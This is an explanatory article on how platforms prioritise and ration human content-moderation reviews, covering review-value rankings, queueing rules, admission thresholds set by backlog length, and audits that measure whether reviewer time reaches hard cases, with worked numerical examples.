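Meta said it stopped reviewing posts in order of arrival because reviewers had spent most of their time on posts that users reported, and too many of those were minor violations or clearly broke no rule. Many of the resulting decisions were also of little use for training its models. King and Gotimer acknowledged when they announced the change that reviewers would be less likely to look at reports of minor violations that few people were seeing.

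A platform that ignores virality can leave up the posts that do the most damage. In Tonneau and colleagues' audit of Twitter, hateful tweets that quickly drew likes, replies and shares were no more likely to disappear than other hateful tweets, and possibly less likely. The queue in their simulation therefore ranked tweets by both predicted hatefulness and engagement in the first ten minutes. Such a ranking needs a score with many possible values. The researchers also tested GPT-5.1, but it gave only a yes or no for each tweet, which can filter a queue but can't rank the flagged tweets.

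### What a minute of review is worth

*Review value* combines these factors with the time a review takes. Makhijani and colleagues define it as the rate of bad experiences that a review prevents, relative to the cost and effort of the review. For a post that stays up until someone reviews it, a simple version is:

Review value = chance of a violation × expected views × severity ÷ minutes of review

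Only future views count, since a review can't undo past ones. In this invented example, each item expects 1,000 more views.

| Item | Chance of a violation | Severity | Minutes | Value per minute |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 950 |
| B | 0.50 | 1 | 2 | 250 |
| C | 0.10 | 10 | 2 | 500 |

The best order is A, C, B. Ranking only by likelihood of violation would give A, B, C, which puts C, the possible severe violation, last even though reviewing it is worth twice as much per minute as reviewing B.

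Both orders start with A, the item on which the classifier is least likely to be wrong. In 95 cases out of 100, the reviewer would only confirm that A breaks a rule. The value of 950 holds only if A stays up until a person sees it. If the software removes A at once, a review can only correct a wrongful removal. Suppose each view lost to a wrongful removal counts as 1 unit of harm. Reviewing A is then worth 0.05 × 1,000, or 50 per minute, and the order becomes C, B, A.

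The value of a review therefore depends on what would happen without it. If the platform instead hides C until someone reviews it, as TikTok does with some flagged videos, the delay mostly harms an uploader who has a 90% chance of being innocent. Assuming the same harm per lost view, reviewing C is worth 450 per minute, almost as much as before but for a different reason.

According to Social Media Today, LinkedIn scores each queued item by how likely it is to break a rule and puts the most likely violations first. LinkedIn said that it automatically decided about 10% of queued content and had cut the average time to catch a violation by about 60%. It also said that the system let reviewers focus on severe and ambiguous content, but ranking by likelihood puts an ambiguous post behind every near-certain violation still in the queue. Reviewers would reach ambiguous posts sooner if the software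 decided more of the near-certain violations itself.

The formula overstates the value of reviewing a contested case. If B has a probability of 0.50 because careful reviewers disagree about it, one person's decision is worth much less than 250 per minute.

### Checking whatever spreads

One of the two ranking formulas that Makhijani and colleagues describe doesn't use the likelihood of violation at all. It is for monitoring popular posts, and the aim is coverage, the share of widely seen posts that a person has checked:

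Priority = predicted views × max(1, *w*₁*p*₁, *w*₂*p*₂, *w*₃*p*₃)

Here *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the probabilities that a post is about civic matters, health or COVID, and the weights *w* set how much each topic counts. Suppose every weight is 4. A post with 10,000 predicted views and a 90% chance of being about health gets a priority of 36,000, which puts it ahead of a dance video with 30,000 predicted views. A topic probability of 0.25 or less has no effect, because multiplying it by 4 gives at most 1.

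In their tests on simulated data, raising the weights increased coverage of the three topics but lowered overall coverage of popular posts. A weight of about 4 achieved at least half the possible gain for the topics with only a modest overall loss. Facebook hid the actual values on the charts.

This formula can help reviewers find mistakes that a ranking by risk would miss. A popular post that attacks immigrants by calling them "raccoons" would rise to the top even if every classifier rated it safe. But reviewers would also check many harmless popular posts.

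### Learning which risk scores to trust

Meta has many risk models, each designed for one type of violation, and their scores aren't directly comparable. A score of 0.7 for nudity may be stronger evidence than 0.9 for hate speech. Meta first gave each type of violation a fixed share of reviewers. It then moved to a single model for all types, which was more accurate overall but less precise on some violations than the specialised models.

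*Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that combines the specialised models and learns how much weight to give each one. It is a *bandit* algorithm, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), which balances choosing the options that have worked best so far against trying options with less evidence.

Each risk model scores every post. The system divides each model's scores into ranges and uses reviewers' decisions to learn a multiplier for each range that converts the score into expected severity. Posts that break no rule count as zero severity, so if reviewers keep clearing posts that the hate speech model scored between 0.8 and 0.9, the multiplier for that range falls.

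The system then adds an allowance for uncertainty to each multiplier. This allowance shrinks as reviewers judge more posts in that range. The system multiplies each of the post's scores by its adjusted multiplier, and the highest result is the post's predicted severity. For example, suppose a post scores 0.8 for hate speech with an adjusted multiplier of 2, and 0.5 for violence with an adjusted multiplier of 6. The results are 1.6 and 3.0, so its predicted severity is 3.0.

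When a reviewer becomes free, the system combines predicted severity with the growth in predicted views and picks the post whose estimated value is changing fastest. It updates the multipliers every five minutes and gives older decisions less weight.

The allowance helps with new kinds of abuse. When users posted racist emojis about Black footballers after a European Championship final, Meta quickly added a risk model for those emojis in discussions of football. The system could then send some of the flagged posts to reviewers to learn how reliable the new model was. But the system would still miss the "raccoons" post if every model gave it a score near zero, because multiplying a tiny score usually gives another tiny score.

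Meta tested the system against its single-model ranking for 12 days in August 2021. Reviewers completed about 960,000 jobs under the new system and 1.18 million under the old one. The new system increased *integrity value* by 13%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9% to 25.2%, so the true gain could be negligible or almost twice the estimate. Meta dropped the Dari, Pashto and Urdu markets partway through because of world events, so the test provides little evidence of how the ranking performs in a crisis.

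Integrity value is Meta's internal measure of the benefit of taking down violating content:

Integrity value = (predicted future views + a constant) × severity

The constant gives some priority to severe posts that few people will see. A post that breaks no rule has zero severity, so clearing one adds nothing to the measure. The 13% gain therefore means that reviewers found violations that were more severe or likely to be seen more widely. It doesn't show that they corrected more of the software's mistakes.

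Avadhanula and colleagues estimate that the old system would need about 780,000 more reviewer hours a year to match the new one. This estimate probably covers only part of Meta's review work. A 13% gain should take more than 13% more hours, because extra reviewers would work further down the ranking, where each review is worth less. But 780,000 hours is only 2.6% of the total for 15,000 people each working 2,000 hours a year.

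### The cost of making a job wait

Meta adapts the *cμ rule* from scheduling theory when it chooses the fastest-changing post. In this rule, *c* is the penalty for each minute a job waits, and *μ* is the speed of service, in jobs per minute. The job with the highest *c* × *μ* goes first.

Suppose a threat does 10 units of harm a minute and takes five minutes to review, while a scam does 4 units a minute and takes one minute. Multiplying harm per minute by reviews per minute gives 10 × 1/5 = 2 for the threat and 4 × 1 = 4 for the scam, so the scam goes first. It does 4 units of harm before its review ends, and the threat does 60 over six minutes, for a total of 64. If the threat went first, it would do 50 and the scam would do 24, for a total of 74.

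The rule requires the platform to know how harmful each job is and how long it will take. Makhijani and colleagues explain why the theory doesn't fit Facebook. The numbers of jobs and reviewers change over time, and there aren't enough reviewers for the jobs. Reviewers discover how severe a post is only when they open it. The theory also usually assumes that the harm from delay grows at a steady or increasing rate, but a post's views can surge and then stop.

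Lee, Namkoong and Zeng (2024), in *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System*, account for the classifier's mistakes about what kind of post each job contains. They estimate how often each label is wrong and use the average cost of the posts that receive it, whereas a simple version of the rule treats the label as correct.

Suppose the penalty for delay is 20 for a real threat, 12 for a real slur and 1 for a harmless post, and all take the same time to review. The simple rule puts posts labelled "threat" first. But if only 40% of them are threats and the rest are harmless, their average penalty is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 1 = 8.6. If 90% of posts labelled "slur" are slurs and the rest are harmless, their average is 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 1 = 10.9, so those posts should go first. Correcting for wrong labels also raises the priority of posts labelled "harmless" if some of them are really threats.

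Lee and colleagues tested this in a simulated queue of real comments on online articles. Their classifier was right 88% of the time on average, but only 55% of the time for the hardest type of comment. The correction closed about 30% of the gap in delay costs between the simple rule and an ideal one that knew each comment's true type. Among 500 versions of the classifier, some with similar accuracy differed by as much as 15% to 20% on their measure of queueing cost. Some less accurate versions did better than more accurate ones, so a platform should test classifiers in its queue rather than choose one on accuracy alone.

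The researchers chose the costs and review times in this experiment, and reviewers had almost enough time for all the work. The method also assumes that delay becomes more harmful the longer a post waits. That may be true for a few hours while a violent video spreads, but not for a week-old post that nobody is viewing.

### When future views are uncertain

Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues (2025) show in *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* that it can be better to wait and see whether a post spreads before reviewing it. In their example, one text post and one video arrive each period, and the only reviewer can handle one job per period. Half of the videos go viral, but nobody can tell which until the second period. The holding costs can be read as thousands of harmful views.

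| Job | Cost in the first period | Cost in each of the next four |
|---|---:|---:|
| Text post | 2 | 2 |
| Quiet video | 3 | 0 |
| Viral video | 3 | 6 |

A rule based on current views picks the new video, because its 3 views are more than the text post's 2. A rule based on expected total views also picks the new video, because it will get 15 on average and the text post will get 10. Under either rule, the reviewer spends every period on a new video, so each period's text post goes unreviewed and eventually gets 10 views.

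The reviewer would do better to let each new video wait for one period, at a loss of 3. If the previous period's video has gone viral, the reviewer takes it down. Otherwise, the reviewer handles the new text post. Half of the text posts still go unreviewed, at an average loss of 5 per period, but the total loss falls from 10 to 8.

Their method ranks a job by its cost in this period plus its expected future cost, allowing for the chance to review it later. To account for that chance, it assigns a value to a future review, much like the surcharge for scarce time. In the example that value is 10, because one more review would go to a text post and save 10. A viral video in its second period scores 6 + 10 = 16, a new text post scores 2 + 8 = 10 and a new video scores 3 + ½ × 10 = 8, so the new video is ranked last.

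For content moderation, Gocmen and colleagues propose a simpler formula:

Priority = chance of a violation × (recent views + expected remaining views, with a cap)

The cap has to apply to each possible outcome before averaging. In the example, a new video's future cost is either 0 or 24, with an average of 12. Capping that average at 10 would give the video a score of 13 and wrongly put it ahead of the text post. Capping the 24 at 10 before averaging gives an average of 5 and the correct score of 8.

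They compared the formula with rankings like those used at LinkedIn and Meta, in simulations using the view histories of 14,041 YouTube videos. Reviewers had time for 1% to 20% of the queue. The formula produced at least 3.6% fewer views of violating videos than the existing methods. It also needed 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours to match the results of the two methods that use views. The improvement was smaller on simulated online adverts.

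These savings are promising, but nobody has shown them in a working queue. The simulation used real view histories, but it gave every video the same review time and a random probability of violation between 0 and 1, unrelated to its popularity. Meta sponsored the research and employs two of the four authors. This gave the researchers access to knowledge of real queues, but it also makes an independent test desirable. A version given each video's future views did much better than the proposed formula, so better predictions of popularity could save more reviewer time.

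### Likely violations or uncertain cases

The rankings so far are mostly meant to prevent harm from posts already in the queue. A review can also improve the classifier, and the most useful post for that may be one the classifier is unsure about. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *TAR on Social Media*, compared these goals using technology-assisted review, a method from civil litigation. Lawyers label some documents, a model learns from the labels and picks the next batch, and the process repeats until they have found enough relevant documents.

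The researchers used 115,737 Wikipedia discussion comments, some containing personal attacks, and 61,232 exchanges from ASKfm, a question-and-answer site, some containing cyberbullying. They picked each batch for review in one of three ways: at random, by highest probability of a violation, or by greatest uncertainty. They counted the reviews needed to find 80% of the violations, including those used to train the model and any more needed while working down its final ranking. The table shows the average counts with 8,002 training reviews.

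| Collection | Random | Most likely violations | Most uncertain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wikipedia | 47,106 | 25,950 | 21,144 |
| ASKfm | 42,385 | 30,709 | 30,442 |

Picking uncertain comments and picking likely violations both required far fewer reviews than random selection. On Wikipedia, picking uncertain comments required 19% fewer reviews than picking likely violations, but on ASKfm the difference was under 1%. But with only 1,002 training reviews on Wikipedia, picking likely violations required 52,931 reviews, more than the 49,011 for random selection, while picking uncertain comments required 39,880.

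Yang and colleagues attribute the Wikipedia result to redundancy. When violations are common, the highest-scoring comments resemble ones the model has already learned from. When violations are rare, the model is uncertain about even the highest-scoring comments, so the two methods choose similar batches. Violations are rare on large platforms but more common in a review queue that software has already filtered, so picking uncertain cases could still work better there.

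The comparison leaves out much of what matters in enforcement. It assumed that every comment took the same effort to review and that none became more harmful while it waited. Picking likely violations also found more of them in the early batches, so a platform could have removed them sooner. The models were simple and based on word counts, so the exact savings may not carry over to newer systems.

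The most uncertain posts are often not the most harmful, so a platform can rank most of its queue by review value and set aside some reviewer time for uncertain posts. If it combines both in one score, it will be hard to tell how much time goes to each.

### Jobs that never reach the front

A ranked queue can leave some jobs waiting indefinitely because more urgent ones keep arriving, a problem called *starvation*. It can affect a whole queue if the reviewers qualified for it are also qualified for a busier queue with higher priority.

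One remedy is to give jobs credit for waiting. The other ranking formula that Makhijani and colleagues describe does this:

Priority = probability of escalation + α × waiting credit

The first term is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the job will need escalation. The credit grows with time in the queue, and α sets how much it counts. If waiting adds 0.02 per hour, a job with a 10% chance of escalation takes 30 hours to match the score of a new job with a 70% chance. At 0.01 per hour, it takes 60 hours. With a higher α, fewer jobs missed their deadlines in the simulations, but jobs that needed escalation took longer.

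If a queue keeps growing, waiting credit eventually outweighs every other factor in the ranking, and reviewers are back to working roughly in order of arrival. An old post may also have few views left to prevent. Waiting credit makes more sense for an appeal or a hidden post, where someone is waiting for an answer and the delay keeps hurting them.

The platform can instead reserve a percentage of reviews for each queue. Makhijani and colleagues simulated this with three groups of queues, A, B and C, where A and C held most of the valuable jobs. Under strict ranking, reviewers took jobs from A first, then B, then C. With reserved percentages, a reviewer asking for a job had a 40% chance of getting one from B and a 60% chance of getting one from A or C, with A taking priority over C.

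With few reviewers, strict ranking produced more review value because reviewers spent most of their time on A. With more reviewers, reserved percentages did better because reviewers also reached the valuable jobs in C. As the number of reviewers grew, decisions on jobs in A got faster under both methods, but more so under strict ranking.

This is weak evidence for reserved percentages in general, because the alternative also moved C out from behind B. The comparison didn't include a strict order of A, C, B, which might have produced even more review value. That order would put B at risk of starvation, and a platform would have to decide how much review value to give up to keep B's jobs moving.

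## Handling more cases than reviewers can read

Improving the queue's order changes which cases wait, but it doesn't give reviewers more time. If cases keep arriving faster than people can review them, the backlog will keep growing unless the platform lets software decide more of them or finds more reviewer time. The platform has to act early, because waits become long even while reviewers still have a little time to spare.

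### How waits grow

The number of open jobs depends on how fast jobs arrive and how long each one stays. *Little's law* gives the relationship:

Open jobs = arrival rate × average turnaround time

If 8,000 jobs arrive each day and are finished an average of six hours after arrival, Little's law implies that about 2,000 are open at a typical moment. The law holds whatever order reviewers work in, provided that the backlog isn't growing indefinitely. If all jobs take equally long to review, reordering them doesn't change how many are open, so it doesn't change the average turnaround. Reviewing threats sooner therefore means reviewing other jobs later.

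Turnaround depends heavily on *utilisation*, the share of reviewers' available time that they spend on jobs. In the simplest textbook model, a single reviewer takes jobs that arrive at random and vary in length:

Average turnaround = average review time ÷ (1 − utilisation)

For a single reviewer doing one-minute reviews, the average turnaround is 5 minutes at 80% utilisation, 20 minutes at 95% and 100 minutes at 99%. Queues form because cases come in bursts, and a reviewer can't save idle minutes from a quiet morning for a busy afternoon. Large teams have much shorter waits at the same utilisation because whoever is free takes the next case, but their waits also climb steeply near 100%.

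Makhijani and colleagues show this by simulating a staffing change. Reviewers in Texas initially handled queue A, and reviewers in India and the Philippines handled queues B and C. Moving queue B to Texas raised the work there by about 3%, from 1,601 hours to 1,653, while reviewers' available time stayed at 1,660 hours. Utilisation rose from 96.4% to 99.6%, and average turnaround rose from about three minutes to 22.

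After the move, Texas's spare time fell from 59 hours to 7, and the team needed that time to catch up after each burst of jobs. A manager who only compared hours of work with hours of staff would have approved the move, since Texas still had enough people.

### When 10,000 jobs arrive and reviewers can do 8,000

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10,000 jobs arrive every day and reviewers can complete 8,000. The backlog grows by 2,000 jobs a day and reaches 60,000 after 30 days, which is seven and a half days of work. The effect on users depends on which jobs reviewers leave undone.

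| Rule | Open jobs after 30 days | Time to a decision | Who bears the cost |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Oldest first | 60,000 | 7.5 days for every new job | Everyone, but mostly people harmed by fast-spreading posts |
| Most valuable first | 60,000 | Hours for most jobs, never for the rest | People whose reports or hidden posts rank low |
| Admit only the 8,000 most valuable | Less than a day's work | Hours for admitted jobs, seconds for the rest | People affected by wrong automated decisions |

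Reviewing the oldest case first gives every case a turn, but the reviews soon lose most of their value. Each day of overload adds a quarter of a day to the wait. If posts get nearly all their views in the first two days, from the eighth day of overload reviewers prevent very little harm, because almost everyone interested has already seen the videos they take down. Late answers to appeals are still useful, but by then a suspended shop has lost a week of sales.

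Ranking jobs by review value means the most useful reviews still get done. However, 2,000 jobs a day never reach the front of the queue, and the people waiting for an answer may never learn why. Ranking can also make the platform's statistics look better than its service. If the platform measures turnaround only on completed jobs, the average could be two hours while 60,000 jobs remain unread.

Under admission control, the platform turns away the 2,000 least valuable jobs on arrival and lets the software's decision stand. Reviewers see roughly the same posts as they would under ranking, but users whose jobs are turned away get an answer immediately and can appeal. If the software is wrong about 5% of those jobs, it makes 100 mistakes a day that no reviewer catches. The platform has to judge each post before it knows whether the post will spread, so it needs a way to create a new job if views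 rise sharply later. It also can't turn away complaints that EU law requires staff to handle.

The platform should admit fewer than the 8,000 jobs a day that reviewers can complete, because admitting all of them would bring utilisation to 100%. To keep it at 96.4%, as in Texas before the move, the platform would admit about 7,700 jobs and leave 2,300 to the software. The software would decide 300 more jobs a day, but the jobs sent to reviewers would have a much shorter wait.

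### Letting the queue set the threshold

A daily quota is too crude when arrivals and staffing change by the hour. Lykouris and Weng propose a rule that uses the current length of the queue. The platform admits a post if the loss that a review would avoid, suitably weighted, is at least as large as the congestion it would add:

β × *r* × ℓ ≥ *Q*

Here *r* is the expected loss per hour if the software makes the better of its two automatic decisions, and ℓ is the number of hours for which people will view the post. *Q* is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The weight β sets how long a queue the platform will tolerate to avoid one unit of loss. Queue length counts against admitting a post because each admitted post can delay others. Lee and colleagues also account for this delay when they rank jobs.

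In the earlier example, 90 of every 100 posts are worth $1 each to readers and the other ten do $8 of harm each. The software leaves these posts up, so a perfect review would avoid an average loss of 80 cents per post. If β is 50 waiting posts per dollar, a post of this type goes to a reviewer as long as no more than 40 posts of the same type are waiting.

A reviewer reads the post on a quiet Tuesday, when 12 cases are waiting, but an identical post stays up without a review on the evening after a shooting, when 41 are waiting. A possible death threat with an avoidable loss of $8 would still enter the review queue that evening, because its limit is 400 waiting cases.

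The queue length works like the surcharge for scarce time, except that it adjusts by itself, without anyone forecasting the workload. It also caps the backlog at 41 posts of this type, because the platform stops admitting them once more than 40 are waiting. When a reviewer becomes free, the system multiplies the number of waiting posts of each type by how quickly people can review them. It then gives the reviewer the oldest post of the type with the highest result.

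Lykouris and Weng's extended version groups types of posts that take about equally long to review and counts the posts waiting in the group. Counting only posts of the same type works badly if there are thousands of types, because each might have just one post waiting while the whole queue is very long. Counting every waiting post would ignore that a quick review delays other posts less than a slow one.

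### How well the rule performs

Lykouris and Weng prove a limit on how much worse their rule can do than an idealised plan that uses the same reviewers. For a given number of post types, the average extra loss grows no faster than the square root of the time posts stay in view, so if posts stayed in view 100 times as long, the limit would be about ten times as high.

Leaving everything to software can make the extra loss grow in proportion to that time, so it could be 100 times as high. Sending everything to human reviewers can be as bad, because the queue grows until reviews come too late to matter. A fixed threshold has the same worst case as leaving everything to software, since a surge may consist entirely of posts that the threshold keeps from human review. The guarantee for the new rule holds even when arrivals and staffing change over time.

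They also tested the rule in a simulation with two types of post. Staffing alternated between nine reviewers for 4,000 periods and two for 1,000, enough to review about 63% of the posts. The rule's extra loss stayed close to zero, while five policies that ignored the length of the queue did much worse. One of the five adjusted its admissions to the arrival rates and the number of reviewers, so knowing the expected workload did not make up for ignoring the actual backlog.

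The simulation used artificial posts, and the rule used accurate information about how harmful each type tended to be. The simulation also assumed that a post does the same harm in every period until people stop viewing it, which poorly describes posts that go viral and then disappear.

### A separate queue for learning

A real platform has to learn from its reviewers' decisions how harmful each type of post is. Meta's bandit algorithm includes an allowance for uncertainty, which is meant to get unfamiliar types some reviews, but Lykouris and Weng show that such an allowance can fail completely.

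In their example, half of the text posts are harmful, and text posts stay in view for a long time. Videos are harmful 95% of the time but stay in view for only about a hundredth as long. The text posts arrive first and build up a long queue. More text posts than videos are always waiting, so reviewers never get to a video. Without any reviewed videos to learn from, the software estimates that videos do no harm on average and leaves them all up.

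One solution is a second queue that holds at most one post. A post can enter if the queue is empty and past reviews leave real doubt about whether its type does more harm than good. Reviewers take this post before anything else. The limit keeps reviews done to learn about a type of post from using up time the platform needs for enforcement.

In another simulation, videos stayed in view for a tenth as long as text posts. The version without the second queue reviewed no videos in 100,000 periods, while reviews in the version with it showed early on that videos were mostly harmful. The second queue helped less when videos stayed in view for nearly as long as text posts, because the ordinary rule then sent some videos to reviewers anyway.

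Even the second queue would miss the "raccoons" post if the software grouped it with thousands of harmless ones about animals.

All these results depend on Lykouris and Weng's assumption that reviewers are always right. With the earlier prices, if reviewers misjudge 10% of posts, a review avoids an average loss of 63 cents instead of 80, and the limit should fall from 40 waiting posts to 31. If they misjudge 30%, a review avoids an average loss of only 29 cents, and the limit should fall to 14.

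### When the software gets worse during a surge

A breaking news event can bring more posts and also make the classifier less accurate, because people start using new words and images. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, prove in a mathematical model that the best policy sends fewer cases to reviewers as the backlog grows, but more as the classifier becomes less reliable.

They also find a limit beyond which no policy can maintain the safety standard without the queue growing endlessly. Suppose a platform promises human review of every post its software has at least a 10% chance of getting wrong. On an ordinary day there are 6,000 such posts, and reviewers can handle 8,000. During a crisis the software gets worse, and the number rises to 11,000. The platform can't keep its promise by reordering the queue. It has to find more reviewer time, improve the software or openly accept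 a higher risk of error for a while.

Wang and Rachev note that retraining a model can take from hours to weeks. A platform can keep some reviewer time free for when a model is being retrained, although this looks wasteful on ordinary days. It also has to notice that the classifier has become less reliable, which is difficult if the classifier's confidence stays the same.

### Other ways to relieve the queue

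Merging duplicate jobs is often the easiest way to reduce the workload. If the 10,000 daily jobs concern only 7,500 posts, merging brings the workload below capacity without leaving any post unread. But two reports about the same post can concern different problems. One user may report the car-park video for violence, while another reports it because it shows her home address. A reviewer who sees only the first complaint might leave the address up. Merging near-copies is riskier, since the same clip of an attack may appear in a news report and in a post praising the attacker.

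The platform can also show a post to fewer people while the post waits for review. Suppose this cuts a post's views from 1,000 an hour to 200 during a five-hour wait. If 30 of 100 such posts break a rule, the limit prevents 120,000 harmful views, but the other 70 posts lose 280,000 views. That may be worthwhile for suspected incitement but not for suspected rudeness. Once the platform has contained the harm, it has less reason to review the post quickly, so a temporary limit could last until nobody is interested in the post.

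According to GovInsider's *The human-review queue is the next digital divide*, an opinion article about AI in public services, institutions should normally bear uncertainty themselves instead of passing it on to citizens. This is harder for a platform, because limiting a doubtful post passes the uncertainty to the uploader, while not limiting it passes the uncertainty to the people the post targets.

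Some evidence supports adapting the response during a surge. In *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation*, Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues (2026) simulated a moderator that repeatedly checks conditions across a platform and chooses its measures accordingly. Compared with the alternatives they tested, this approach used severe measures more selectively, and the platform recovered better from surges of harmful content from outside. They studied how to choose measures, not how to manage a review queue, so the result doesn't show how much reviewer time a platform would save.

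A second automated check can settle some cases before they reach a person. *When to Screen, When to Bypass* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) models a similar arrangement, in which a language model checks the work of other AI systems before people approve it. When human reviewers are the bottleneck, the best policy is to use the checker as much as possible. But the checker also rejects some good work, which the AI systems then have to redo. If those systems are already at capacity, more checking reduces how much work gets finished, even when the checker has spare capacity.

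In moderation, the rework comes back as appeals and repeated reports. Suppose a second model settles 3,000 of the 10,000 daily jobs. At 1.5 minutes each, the other 7,000 take 10,500 of the reviewers' 12,000 minutes. If each returning case takes three minutes, the team can handle 500 a day, so the backlog starts growing again when more than one in six of the settled cases come back. Mistakes that nobody appeals or reports again stay uncorrected, and the second model may share many of the first one's errors.

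The extra automation also has a cost. *Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026) studies a customer-service chatbot that passes unresolved requests to a human agent. Spending more on the chatbot's attempts shortens the agent's queue but makes the chatbot more expensive to run, while spending too little can overload the agent.

YouTube relied more on automated moderation in 2020, when the pandemic closed offices. Makhijani and colleagues cite press reports that it removed more videos in one quarter than ever before, and that it brought back human moderators that year. The record number of removals suggests that YouTube chose to remove doubtful videos rather than leave them up, so its mistakes would have harmed uploaders rather than viewers. However, more uploads or violations could also have raised the total.

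Closing old reports without reviewing them clears a backlog quickly. Many of the 60,000 open jobs in the example may concern posts that hardly anyone views any more, so reviewing them would prevent little harm. But the people who reported those posts get no decision, and the posts can start circulating again. An account that has broken the rules ten times may appear to have a clean record because the reports about it were never reviewed. EU law requires a decision on a report of illegal content, although software may make that decision.

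Closing reports without review can hide a backlog by shortening the queue, so a platform should count these closures separately from reviews. GovInsider recommends tracking the oldest case and the 90th-percentile waiting time, which only one case in ten exceeds. It also suggests setting a maximum age for cases and a clear trigger for adding staff, changing the threshold or pausing the automation.

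Hiring avoids most of these compromises, but it is slow and expensive. The platform in the example needs 25% more reviewer time to stop the backlog from growing, and about 30% more to get utilisation back to 96.4%. Clearing the existing 60,000 jobs within a month would take another 2,000 reviews a day. Makhijani and colleagues note that most staffing changes require long-term planning and are hard to reverse. Testing a change on part of the workforce is also difficult, because reviewers share queues and a change in one affects the others. Facebook therefore simulates extra staff or a sudden increase in jobs before it commits to a change.

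### When identical posts get different treatment

When thresholds move with the length of the queue, two identical posts can get different outcomes. At the prices used earlier, a post that scores 0.80 goes to a reviewer when the team has time for the full review band of 0.05 to 0.90. When the team is busy and the band narrows to 0.15 to 0.70, the software removes the same post. If the scores are calibrated, one in five such posts breaks no rule, and the person who wrote it might reasonably object that a post should not come down just because other people were posting a lot that evening.

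A fixed threshold doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. If the queue is overloaded, one of two identical posts may be reviewed within an hour and the other after a week, when the decision hardly matters. A moving threshold changes the chance that a person will catch the software's mistake, but not the platform's rules.

The objection is stronger when busy periods affect some users more than others. For example, a riot in one city produces a surge of posts in one language about one group of people. The local team's threshold then moves furthest for people who are arguing about the riot or asking for help, so they lose human review when mistakes about their posts could do the most damage. A yearly average would hide this.

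Moving thresholds therefore seem defensible for reviews that the platform chooses to do, but not for complaints that people have a right to have considered by staff. The platform can also limit how far a threshold moves in each language. If it records the threshold's value with every decision, an auditor can find the posts that would have gone to a reviewer on a quieter day. When the queue shortens, reviewers can start with the removals from the busy period that are still in force.

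## Measuring whether reviewer time goes to hard cases

A platform can decide how much each kind of error matters, rank its queue and record every threshold, and still send its reviewers the wrong posts. It can't detect this from its ordinary records, because they include human judgements only on posts that the routing system sent to reviewers. It has to use the random audit sample, for which it has already set aside reviewer time.

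### Running the audit

The platform first defines a hard case and keeps that definition for as long as it wants to compare results. For example, an item could count as hard if a panel of three reviewers with the full context clearly disagrees with the software's decision, or if the panel remains split. This definition slightly undercounts hard cases, because the panel finds no mistake when the software is right by chance.

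Panelists also press the wrong button by accident. If each of them does so on 2% of easy posts, at least one of the three will dissent on about 6% of them (1 − 0.98³). In a sample where only 1% of posts are hard, most of the apparent disagreements would be accidents, so someone has to ask each dissenting panelist whether they meant it.

Next, before a reviewer opens a post, the software records what it would have done without a review. For a post in the review band, that is whichever of the two automatic actions is expected to do less harm. Without this record, nobody can tell later whether the review changed the outcome. The platform should also save the score, the thresholds and the versions of the model and the rule.

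The platform then draws its audit sample at random from both the posts that people reviewed and the posts that the software decided alone. The 2026 paper *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* describes a working system that does this, in which quality checkers sample the labels software accepted by itself at the same rate as labels from people.

Leaving automated decisions out of an audit can hide most of the errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) looked for wrong labels in ImageNet, a photo collection used to test image recognition. Checking only the photos that software had flagged as suspicious gave an error rate of 6%. Experts then checked a random selection of unflagged photos, a group nine times as large, and the estimate rose to about 20%.

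The panelists judge each post separately, without seeing the software's score, the first reviewer's decision or which stream the post came from. Three opinions on every post may be too expensive, and *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (2026) shows a cheaper arrangement. A single junior fact-checker labelled many of the posts. To estimate how often junior labels were wrong, the researchers used a smaller set that senior colleagues had also reviewed. Auditors make mistakes too, as *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* (2023) points out, so the panel should occasionally get posts that experts have already settled.

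Finally, the platform weights the audit results to represent the full volume. If it audits 1,000 of 10,000 reviewed posts, each audited post counts as 10. If it audits 2,000 of 1,000,000 automated decisions, each audited decision counts as 500.

### Four measures and a worked example

The audit supplies the numbers for four measures:

Hard-case share = hard cases reviewed ÷ all cases reviewed

Hard-case reach = hard cases reviewed ÷ all hard cases

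Change rate = reviews that changed the software's decision ÷ all reviews

Errors prevented per hour = (mistakes corrected − correct decisions spoiled) ÷ reviewer hours

In this invented example, people review 10,000 items on an average day and the software decides another 1,000,000 alone. Over a month, the platform audits 1,000 of the reviewed items and 2,000 of the automated decisions.

The panel finds that 30% of the reviewed items are hard, or 3,000 a day. It finds that 20 of the 2,000 automated decisions are hard, which scales up to about 10,000 a day across all automated decisions. Reach is therefore 3,000 out of 13,000, or 23%. Because the estimate of 10,000 rests on only 20 hard cases, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 6,500 to 15,400. Reach could therefore be between 16% and 32%, before allowing for sampling error in the 30%.

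If hard cases take four minutes each and easy ones take one minute, the 3,000 hard cases take up 12,000 of the day's 19,000 review minutes. That is 63% of reviewers' time, although hard cases are 30% of the items.

A reach of 23% is far higher than the 1% that would result from sending 10,000 posts to reviewers at random. Even if reviewers spent all 19,000 minutes on hard cases, they would get through only 4,750 of them, for a reach of 37%. Going beyond that would take more reviewers, faster reviews or software that makes fewer mistakes.

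The platform calculates the other two measures by comparing the software's decision, the reviewer's decision and the panel's answer for each of the 1,000 reviewed items in the sample.

| Panel's finding | Items | Reviewer changed the software's decision |
|---|---:|---:|
| Software clearly wrong | 160 | 130 |
| Contested | 140 | 40 |
| Easy, software right | 700 | 30 |

Reviewers changed 200 decisions, so the change rate is 20%. Only 130 of those changes corrected a clear mistake, and 30 made a correct decision wrong. That is a net gain of 100 correct decisions in the sample, or 1,000 a day. The day's reviews take 317 hours, so reviewers prevent a net of about 3.2 errors an hour.

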